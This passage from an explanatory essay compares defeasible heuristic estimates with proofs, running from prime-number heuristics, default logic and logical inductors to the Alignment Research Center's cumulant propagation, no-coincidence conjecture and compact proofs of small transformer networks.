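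Opinion without such an argument can still be informative. Before August 2026, Epoch AI's description of the rank-30 problem said that a curve of rank 30 probably existed. This was right, although the estimate of Park and colleagues gave no reason to expect one. Mathematicians also seem to be better at judging whether a statement is true than at proving it correctly. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, when a proof turns out to be flawed, its conclusion is much more often true than false. The real tendency may be even stronger, because no counterexample can expose a flawed proof of a true theorem, so the flaw can go unnoticed.

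### One in 73 million

Outside mathematics, people may use the presumption of independence when they already have a reason to reject it. In 1999 an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified about cot deaths (sudden infant deaths with no identified cause) and the chance of two in one family. A study put the risk of one cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a family like Clark's, in which nobody smoked, someone had a job and the mother was over 26. Meadow squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two, which he said would happen about once in a hundred years.

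Squaring would be a sensible default for someone who knew nothing about how the deaths might be related. But brothers share genes and a home, and either could put both at risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all the risk fell on one family in a hundred. Each child in those families would have a 1 in 85 chance of dying, and the chance of two deaths in a randomly chosen family would be

1/100 × 1/85 × 1/85 ≈ 1/720,000,

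which is about a hundred times Meadow's figure. The average risk for a single child would be the same as before.

Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Double infant murders are also very rare, and the jury needed to know which explanation was more likely given that two children had died. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about nine to one. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting an infection, but the judges also criticised the statistic.

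Number theorists can take as long as they need to test their estimates by counting more primes or proving theorems about them. Nobody could check Meadow's figure by observing the Clark family again, and the jury could not wait for better statistics.

### Which cases people remember

Lists of examples like these make estimates seem to fail more often than they do. Maier's theorem and the bias in the last digits of consecutive primes became well known because they were surprising. Hardly anyone writes a paper to report that the number of twin primes below yet another limit came out as expected.

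Some failures also go unrecorded because a mathematician who sees at once that an estimate is wrong usually discards it. Park and colleagues mention an earlier heuristic by Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg, who started with one elliptic curve and considered its twists, a family of closely related curves. If certain patterns of points were randomly distributed, no twist would have a rank above 8. Rubin and Silverberg knew that this is wrong for any curve whose own rank is above 8, and Park and colleagues presume that this is why the two never conjectured a limit.

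Knowing the answer in advance also makes success easier. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan already had the counts when they worked out why consecutive primes share a last digit less often than expected. They used formulas that were decades old, which limited how far they could adjust the result. Someone with more freedom could keep adding corrections until the estimate matched, then leave out any that would spoil the match.

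The twin prime formula avoids this problem because Hardy and Littlewood published it long before anyone could count the pairs below 10¹⁵. But the counts below different limits all test the same formula, so they can't establish a general failure rate. To measure that, people would have to write down estimates for many unrelated problems and wait for the answers. Even if the first 30 were all correct, a failure rate of 9% would still be plausible, since 30 independent estimates would all succeed about 6% of the time at that rate.

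## Can defeasible estimates be given rules as exact as those of proof?

Someone who already knows the answer can keep correcting an estimate until it matches, because no rule determines which corrections are allowed. Exact rules would remove that freedom. A program given the same considerations would produce the same estimate whoever ran it, just as a proof checker gives the same result for the same proof. Researchers have written exact rules for deciding which defeasible conclusions to accept, but so far only partial systems for producing numerical estimates.

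### Default logic

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published default logic, which adds a new kind of rule to ordinary logic. Each default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. The standard example is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x).

If x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with everything else we accept, we may conclude that x flies. This rule lets us conclude that a condor flies. It doesn't apply to a penguin, which is also a bird, because we know that penguins don't fly. The rule itself doesn't have to list these exceptions.

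Applying defaults until no more apply gives a set of conclusions called an extension. There may be more than one. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that, by default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Whichever default we apply first blocks the other, so there is one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and so has no view on whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one, and may conclude both that he was and that he wasn't.

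There may also be no extension. An example is the default "if it is consistent that the alarm works, conclude that it doesn't". Applying it destroys its justification, but as long as we don't apply it, it remains applicable. Under the strict definition, a sceptical reasoner then accepts every statement, because there is no extension in which any statement fails. One badly written default about an alarm can therefore make all our conclusions about birds useless. Reiter proved that this can't happen if each default's justification is the same as its conclusion, as in the rule for birds.

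### Which arguments stand

Pollock's system labels individual arguments, so it contains this kind of damage better. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock's System*, sets out the rules. We draw a graph of everything a person has inferred, showing which steps rest on which and which defeat which. Then we mark steps as "defeated" or "undefeated":

- A step is undefeated if neither it nor anything it rests on has a defeater.
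- Otherwise, it is undefeated exactly when the steps directly beneath it are all undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
- It is defeated exactly when a step directly beneath it is defeated or it has an undefeated defeater.

We may leave a step blank only if we can't extend the labelling further. A conclusion stands if every such labelling marks it undefeated.

In the swan example, nothing defeats Simon's report that Herbert is incompetent. The report defeats Herbert's testimony, so the conclusion that all swans are white stands again. When two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, there are two labellings, and each friend's claim is undefeated in only one of them. So neither claim stands, which agrees with Pollock's view that a person should believe neither friend.

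An argument that defeats itself can't be labeled "undefeated" or "defeated". If it were undefeated, it would have an undefeated defeater, itself, and so would be defeated. If it were defeated, it would need an undefeated defeater, but the only candidate is itself. It therefore gets no label and we can't rely on it, but unrelated arguments keep their labels.

These rules are as exact as a proof checker's, but someone has to supply the arguments and say which ones defeat which. The rules also don't merge two competing estimates into a third. For the three-coin circuit, they would register that the shared bit undercuts the estimate of 3/8, but they wouldn't produce 1/4 unless someone supplied a separate argument for it.

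### The cost of checking for exceptions

Defeasible conclusions can be hard to reach, even though they are weaker than proven ones. Georg Gottlob showed this in 1992 for default logic, even when it is restricted to true-or-false statements joined by AND, OR and NOT.

In ordinary logic, we can decide whether a conclusion follows by searching for a setting of the variables that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. With defaults, we also have to consider which of them can be applied together. Ten unrelated conflicts like the one about Nixon give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions, each of which involves its own ordinary deductions. Gottlob proved that, under a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, even a computer that could settle any ordinary deduction in one step would have no method for deciding what follows from a set of defaults that is fast in every case.

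The difficulty comes partly from checking the justification. Before using the rule about birds, we have to make sure that nothing we accept implies that this bird can't fly. Showing that there is no such objection is the kind of work that makes proofs laborious, and for statements about infinitely many objects, no program can always do it.

The twin prime estimate takes little work because nobody checks whether what we already know implies a reason not to multiply the two probabilities. We multiply them as long as we haven't noticed such a reason. An estimate that included this check would take more work and could still be defeasible.

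### Learning from a track record

Another approach is to produce probabilities and judge them by their results. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more theorems. It works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are also programs, and the inductor must set its prices so that no fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

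Suppose the market keeps giving a 30% probability to claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, but only a tenth of those digits are 7s. A trader that always sells shares in these claims keeps getting richer, so the price must fall. Unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the price settles near 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set prices this way, though theirs is far too slow to use.

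Christiano and colleagues point out that such a system wouldn't recognise a good heuristic argument when it first appeared. Showing it the argument for infinitely many twin primes wouldn't change the probability it gave to the conjecture. A trader that used similar arguments could make money by predicting how many twin primes lie in successive ranges, and the market would eventually follow it. The system would then rely on the arguments because they had worked before.

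People don't always need a record of this kind. Anyone who sees the identity that turns one solution of a³ + b³ = c³ into another can tell immediately that it undermines the estimate, even if they have never seen a similar case. Christiano and colleagues grant that people may have learned to trust heuristic arguments in general because such arguments have worked before, but they want to write down what people learned, and a logical inductor only models how one might learn it.

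### Six conditions for an estimator

The heuristic estimator is meant to do that job. Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that a good one should meet:

1. The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. For any proof that X is not negative, there is a matching argument. Once the estimator has it, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
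4. Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
5. Repeating the arguments or putting them in a different order doesn't change it either.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Some of the conditions have exact consequences. Suppose someone proves that X = Y. Then neither X − Y nor Y − X is negative, so the estimate of X − Y has to be 0, and X and Y must get the same estimate. An estimator that met the conditions would therefore have to give the same estimate to the two circuits that got 3/8 and 30/64, once it had a proof that they compute the same function.

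But nobody has given an exact meaning to "irrelevant" or to "a reason to think that X and Y are related", and defining those terms is most of the difficulty. When Christiano and colleagues published the list in 2022, they knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. They also didn't think meeting all six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

It is easy to write a program that applies the presumption of independence badly. Such a program could, for example, treat a statement about all whole numbers as an infinite series of separate claims and multiply their probabilities. The result would nearly always be 0, even for theorems.

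Another idea is to start from Cramér's random set and let people add any fact they can prove about the primes. The program would then consider only random sets that share this fact. This would be a natural way to correct for odd and even numbers, but Christiano and colleagues note that it would let people argue for anything. For example, someone could add this statement: "Either no two members of the set between one million and two million differ by 2, or the members from 3 to one million are exactly the primes in that range." It is true of the primes because its second half is. A random set is very unlikely to satisfy either half. But matching tens of thousands of primes exactly is far less likely than having no pairs that differ by 2, so nearly every random set that satisfies the whole statement does so through its first half. We would conclude that there are no twin primes between one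 million and two million, when there are thousands.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also wanted to test an estimator on arguments that mathematicians already find convincing. For twin primes, once the estimator has been given some formal version of the usual argument, its estimate should stay near the Hardy–Littlewood figure, even if an opponent adds misleading arguments. Someone could pass such a test by writing the expected answers into the program, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep some problems private.

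### Keeping track of covariances

Their best attempt at an estimator estimates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers. The inputs z₁, z₂ and so on are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The simplest method uses only averages. For the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), it multiplies the factors' averages, 0 and 1, to get an estimate of 0. But z₂ appears in both factors, which gives them a covariance of 1. Adding this covariance corrects the estimate to 1, which is exact.

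Covariance propagation does this for a whole circuit. It goes through the gates in order and works out each gate's average, variance and covariance with every earlier gate. At a multiplication gate, the calculation depends on how three quantities vary together, which the covariances don't determine, so the method assumes that the three follow a joint normal distribution.

That assumption can fail. Suppose we toss two fair coins. Let X and Y be the results, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let Z = XY. Any two of these three quantities are independent, so all the pairwise covariances are 0. But the three together are dependent, because XYZ = X²Y² = 1 for every toss.

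Cumulants measure such relations. The cumulant of one quantity is its average, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of three, written κ(X, Y, Z), is whatever remains of the average of XYZ after we account for the averages and covariances:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

For the coins, all the other terms on the right are 0, so the cumulant is 1. Similar formulas exist for four or more quantities. In a joint bell curve, all cumulants of three or more quantities are 0.

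Cumulant propagation turns the presumption of independence into an exact procedure. An argument is a list of cumulants for the program to calculate as it goes through the circuit, treating every other cumulant as 0. Joining two lists combines the arguments. The procedure meets every condition Christiano and colleagues set except respect for proofs.

### A square with a negative average

The failure appears with only three quantities. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1. The program has worked out that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, but it has not worked out Cov(X, Z). What is the average of (X − 2Y + Z)²?

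Multiplying out the square gives

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Cumulant propagation sets the unknown covariance to 0 and estimates the average of a square as −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative.

The default covariance of 0 contradicted information the program already had. X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that their covariance with each other must lie between 0.62 and 1.

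A better default is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y, which is Tao's advanced heuristic again. The covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, the one as spread out as the known facts allow, gives the same estimate.

This repair also works for longer chains. Suppose y₁ to y₅ each have variance 1 and each adjacent pair has covariance 0.9. If we set the other covariances to 0, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is −2.2. Setting them to 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561 for pairs two, three and four places apart gives about 1.06. Christiano and colleagues have a fast way to fill in the missing covariances when the known ones form a chain or a branching tree, but not for every pattern.

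If every impossible negative answer were replaced with 0, the estimates would no longer add up, since the separate terms of the first square still total −1.2. The replacement would also discard everything the program had learned.

Calculating every covariance would also solve the problem, but it takes more work, and higher cumulants are too numerous for this remedy. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy isn't always possible either. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and its third and fifth cumulants are 0. If we set the sixth to 0 as well, the average of (100X − X³)² is about −9,000, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. If we leave the sixth unspecified, no distribution has the greatest entropy. We can always get closer to the entropy of a normal distribution by making the extreme values rarer and larger, which makes the sixth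 cumulant grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues knew of no remedy that avoids an exponential increase in the work.

### A guarantee for random networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling for the same effort. This led to a theorem about cumulant propagation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The task is to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a neural network with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, with a mean squared error of about ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². A version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of about n when the network is wide enough. The proof applies when ε² is no larger than about 1/n² and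 each unit transforms its input by a polynomial.

The defaults cause little harm here because different units in a wide random network are only weakly related. Their covariances are typically around 1/√n, so the terms the program leaves out shrink as n grows. A unit's relation to itself doesn't shrink, and setting such terms to 0 would ruin the estimate, so Wu and colleagues calculate them separately.

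The rules of this procedure are exact, and its average error over random weights has a proved limit. But the theorem gives no guarantee for any single network, just as the bound for random 3-SAT formulas gives none for a formula built around a secret solution. It also provides no method for handling a network whose unusual structure makes the defaults wrong.

### Errors that nobody can predict

The six conditions do little to specify how an estimate should change as arguments come in. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed the further principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

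The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101 through √120. With no calculation, the best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90, and learning that the first of these digits is 5 raises it to 90.5. Before any calculation, the estimator's best guess of the estimate it will reach after seeing the first digit should also be 90. If that guess were 91, the estimator would already have a reason to raise its current estimate to 91.

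Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition, called iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that an estimator's errors on a quantity Y be uncorrelated with its estimates of any other quantity X. If the estimates of Y tend to be too low whenever the estimate of X is high, we can improve them by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X.

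Both conditions are hard to use because they involve estimates of estimates. A program could recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return the required answers as a special case, which would satisfy iterated estimation without making any other estimate more sensible. Without that special case, the program would have to analyse its own complicated code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average. They would choose a large class of problems and require the errors to average 0 over it. This is easier to check, but it gave poor results in two test cases. The first was estimating products of quantities that follow a joint bell curve, where even the simplest kind of estimator that meets the requirement is extremely hard to compute. The second was estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers. To find the permanent, we choose one entry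 from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. An estimator fitted to have the right average errors sometimes gave a negative permanent for a table of positive numbers. Christiano and colleagues abandoned this approach and left open how to make the principle exact.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

All this work assumes that when an estimate fails badly, there is an argument that would have corrected it. Gowers's principle is a similar claim about mathematics in general. Christiano and colleagues ask whether an estimator could have a matching property, which they call soundness. An estimator is sound if, whenever a set of arguments drives its estimated probability of a true statement to 0, some further argument would raise it again.

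Soundness is worthless if it is too easy to achieve. A program that always accepted the most recent argument would be sound, and so would one that assigned a small probability to every statement nobody had disproved.

A hard case is the statement that the usual axioms of set theory are free of contradiction. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would, so the crude estimate is that set theory is inconsistent. Mathematicians believe otherwise because the axioms describe sets built up in stages, starting from simple ones. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an estimator should find this convincing.

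Eric Neyman's 2025 paper for the Alignment Research Center, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, states the idea in a form that someone could in principle refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Some of these circuits have the special property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

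For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten 0s. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten 0s. We should then expect about a thousand such outputs, and the probability of finding none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do produce none, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the ten 0s at the end into ten 1s.

The conjecture is that a fast program V can check explanations for this property. V receives a circuit and a piece of advice, whose length may grow only moderately with the size of the circuit, and must meet two requirements:

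- For every circuit that has the property, some advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input. It was too easy, because V could ignore the advice, try a few random inputs and accept if the output was always 1. In the new version, counterexamples to the property are too rare to find by sampling when n is large.

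Unlike a proof checker, V is allowed to make mistakes. If a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest, we should expect about one forbidden output, so the property holds with probability around 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and the only explanation available may be that the first n bits never change. In that case V would also accept the other 63%, because the same explanation applies to them.

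If V could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would imply that every formula with no solution has a reasonably short proof that it has none, which most experts doubt. The weaker conjecture, which allows V to wrongly accept some circuits, could still be true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the two may be closer than they seem. It adds an assumption under which each further round of checking removes at least a fixed fraction of the circuits that V wrongly accepts. If that fraction were a half, seven rounds would reduce an error rate of 1% to less than 0.01%. Anyone confident that NP and coNP differ may take this as a reason to doubt either the conjecture or the added assumption.

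The Alignment Research Center expects that nobody will be able to prove the conjecture even if it is true, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by accident.

The principle also needs a way to tell real coincidences from ones that people find by searching. Gowers relies on mathematicians' sense of which statements are natural. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, would use the length of the statement instead. There are 1,024 descriptions of ten bits, so if each describes an event with a 1% chance of happening, about ten of those events will happen by chance and need no explanation.

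### An objection from the length of proofs

DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, finds it strange that Gowers's principle works at all. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture fails because some thousand-digit even number is not the sum of two primes. We could prove this by going through every smaller prime, but such a long list would hardly count as a good reason, so DeDeo holds that a good reason requires at least a reasonably short proof. If NP and coNP differ, the number of true logical statements without short proofs grows exponentially with the statements' length. DeDeo therefore asks why mathematicians keep finding truths that have good reasons.

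Part of the answer is that a truth can be hard to prove without being a coincidence. A random 3-SAT formula with ten clauses per variable almost certainly has no solution, and the estimate shows why, though a resolution proof of this may be exponentially long. DeDeo considers this distinction between good reasons and short proofs, but objects that mathematicians would gain little from believing a lemma they can't prove. That may be true, but the objection concerns the principle's usefulness for finding proofs, and an estimator is meant for cases where nobody expects to find one.

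DeDeo also suggests that mathematicians who trust the principle avoid statements that would be coincidences without a reason, so they would rarely discover that it had failed. Christiano and colleagues think the bias runs the other way, because many researchers would be fascinated by a pattern that nobody could explain and would remember it. They believe that most well-studied patterns in mathematics now have a convincing heuristic explanation, as Chebyshev's bias does. But without an exact definition of an explanation, whether one is convincing remains a matter of judgment.

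### Are logic and statistics one subject?

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at the Alignment Research Center and left unconvinced that there was a single system to find. Arguments like the one for twin primes combine proofs, which belong to logic, with independence assumptions, which belong to statistics, but Vaintrob did not take this as a sign of a deeper theory. Chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA, but that doesn't make chemistry and information theory parts of one science. On this view, simple random models often fit mathematical objects for the same reason they often fit other things, and there is nothing further to formalise.

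In 2025, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Vaintrob partly withdrew the objection because of the no-coincidence principle. Suppose we want to explain why certain circuits never output a string of 0s. One circuit may contain a part that would produce such a string only if it found a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The explanation then has to include the fact that the hypothesis is true, which would have to be proved. Another circuit may scramble its inputs so thoroughly that a hundred 0s in a row are very unlikely, which is a statistical explanation. A language that could express the reasons for all such behaviour would need both kinds of explanation and a way to combine them within one circuit.

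He still expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail. Gödel's theorem implies that no fixed set of axioms can capture every reason. Cryptography raises a different problem, since someone can build a circuit whose behaviour has a simple explanation that nobody can find without a secret key. Neyman's conjecture partly avoids this problem because it requires only that suitable advice exists. The circuit's builder could supply the advice, and V would only have to check it.

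No one has yet designed a language for writing such advice. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests that it might resemble data compression. An object with an unusual property has a shorter description than a typical object of its kind, and that description may show where the usual defaults go wrong. For example, a few rules and a training program are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. But rerunning the program would take an enormous amount of computation, so useful advice would probably also need longer descriptions that are quicker to use. The same essay says that the researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

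## How do proofs and estimates compare on the same neural network?

A neural network is a program that computes an output from an input and a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so anyone who relies on a network may want a guarantee about the rest.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such guarantees for networks with a very simple task. Each network receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. The networks are transformers, the type used in chatbots, but with only one layer. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92% of the lists.

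The researchers first worked out from the weights how the networks do this. A network gives each number in the list a share of influence, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. It then outputs the number with the most influence. In the list (12, 40, 7, 38), the 40 gets about 12 times the share of the 38, and the 12 and the 7 get almost nothing. The last number in the list also slightly affects the output by a separate route.

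### Long proofs and short ones

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a lower limit on accuracy. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
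| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network, while the second relies on the output being a weighted mixture. The second proof covers the list (12, 40, 7, 38) by checking simpler lists, such as (12, 40, 12, 38) and (7, 40, 7, 38), which contain at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all of the simpler lists, it must be right on the original. This takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every list. But a network can fail on one of the simpler lists and still be right on the original, and the proof has to count such cases as failures, which lowers the guarantee to 95.3%.

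The still shorter proofs analyse parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst case for each. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. If y is 0, the parts are 10 and 0, and if y is 1, they are 0 and 10. The score is always 10. But adding the smallest value of each part guarantees only that the score is at least 0, because it treats y as 1 in the first part and 0 in the second. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimum. That adjustment accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

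A single loose bound can make a proof certify almost nothing. One version of the proof replaced a table of weights with a simpler table. It certified 63.3% with a careful bound on the resulting error, but only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, with a standard but looser bound.

Errors from simplifying the network also accumulate. The shares of influence come from multiplying several tables together, and a very simple table approximates the product well. But when the researchers simplified each table before multiplying, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The limit they could prove on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They could see that the errors didn't combine that way, but they had no short proof of it. This is again the difficulty of proving a lack of structure, here in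 a network that only finds the largest of four numbers.

The proofs still give some evidence of how well the researchers understood the networks. Short proofs of the same kind tended to give higher guarantees for networks whose weights fitted the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, by turning the explanation into a proof and checking how short the proof is and how much it guarantees.

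### An estimate for the same network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work and also produced a defeasible estimate for the same model, in a draft by Gabriel Wu. The estimate roughly follows the proof that checks combinations of three numbers, but it approximates the errors instead of limiting their worst case. ARC reports that its results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower limits.

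That comparison leaves out the proof by running the network on every list. This proof gives the exact accuracy, so nobody needs an estimate for this network. But lists of twenty numbers from the same range would give about 10³⁶ inputs, too many to run. We would then have to choose between a short proof with a weak guarantee and an estimate with no guarantee.

People who study networks already make default assumptions of this kind. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one unit detects curves partly by combining signals from an earlier curve detector. A proof that this works would have to rule out any other unit that cancels those signals. Researchers normally assume no such unit exists unless someone finds one. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case limits with typical-case estimates to stop errors from accumulating.

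### Counting surprise in bits

A short proof with a weak guarantee and a long proof with a strong one are hard to rank, because one column of the table is in operations and the other is in percentages. ARC proposes a common unit, the bit, in a method it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads is 1 bit and ten in a row are 10. The total for an explanation is

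surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out. A lower total means a better explanation.

The worked example is the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE because its two halves give opposite results. With no explanation, the TRUE for each of the 256 inputs is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. The total then falls as someone notices more of the wiring:

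| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last gate could have been an AND, so it takes 1 bit to specify that it is an OR. Each TRUE then has a probability of 3/4, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to specify, one for each pair of connections, and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so on its own it hardly helps. The pattern of AND and OR gates takes only 7 more bits and removes all the remaining surprise.

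In this example the best explanation is a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that to be true in general. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function like SHA-256, treating the outputs as random is probably the best anyone can do.

The method also gives a reason to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding its exact opposite below and joining the two with an OR. This took 23 two-way choices, made up of 7 gates, 15 connections and the last gate. The best explanation also has 23 bits. When the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better one. For a network that has only memorised a list of facts, the best explanation may be the list itself.

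### The matching sampling principle

For most purposes, a simpler test of an estimate is how accurate it is compared with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center conjectured that, for every type of network, some deductive estimator does at least as well as sampling if given a suitable explanation of the particular network. It called this the matching sampling principle. If sampling runs the network N times, the estimator gets about the same computing time, and its average squared error must be no larger than sampling's. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. The estimator may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that the network behaves similarly on the others.

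The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for many questions about the network, with the question drawn at random after the explanation is written.

To see the argument for the principle, suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the gap is too large to be an accident, it has a cause that an explanation can identify. Perhaps several gates share an input, as in the three-coin circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. In that case nothing further explains the 49%, but an estimator given the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant can run all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. If it has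 time for only 512, it can run those and assume that half of the rest give a 1.

The argument depends on the no-coincidence principle, in this case the assumption that every large discrepancy has a brief explanation. ARC also has no formal definition of a deductive estimator, so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove or refute in general. Researchers can still test it on one type of network at a time.

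### Rare outputs

Deduction helps most when the output in question is rare. With the three independent one-in-a-million conditions, estimating each probability separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million samples, while waiting for all three to occur together takes about 10¹⁸. ARC wants to use this approach to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic. It imagines a second program that labels each output as catastrophic or not, so that the task is to estimate the average label. The estimator would have to detect from the structure of the two programs that the label depends on separate, independent conditions.

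Wu and colleagues measured the advantage on random networks, using the version of cumulant propagation they had proved a theorem about. They changed the networks so that the average output was the probability that a certain value exceeds 3. They then compared their estimates with those from about 5,700 random samples, which took a similar amount of arithmetic.

Sampling N times estimates a true probability p with a typical error of about √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p itself, so guessing zero would be more accurate. At a probability of about 1 in 570,000, a hundredth of 1/N, the typical error of sampling is ten times the true value, while the deduced estimates were within 30% of it. They remained better than every alternative Wu and colleagues tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

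Ordinary sampling is a weak baseline for this task, though. In earlier work described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that analyze a network's internals also beat naive sampling, but a method that searches for inputs that trigger the rare output did better than both.

### Random networks

For ordinary averages, the theorem establishes that cumulant propagation eventually beats sampling as random networks get wider, but it doesn't give the width required. Wu and colleagues therefore tested networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the squared error of their best methods was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Each layer adds to the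 errors, and nobody knows how to match sampling for very deep random networks or for narrow ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong default by removing the separate calculation of each unit's relation to itself. The error then no longer fell with width. They had found this problem by mathematical analysis before they designed the method.

The estimates need less arithmetic than sampling, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often take longer to run, because nobody has tuned them for the hardware. In 2026, ARC opened a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

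### Trained networks

Trained networks are a harder test than random ones, which do nothing useful. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks that the organisation has been trying to explain. The best-studied ones are trained to take a list of numbers and return the position of the second largest.

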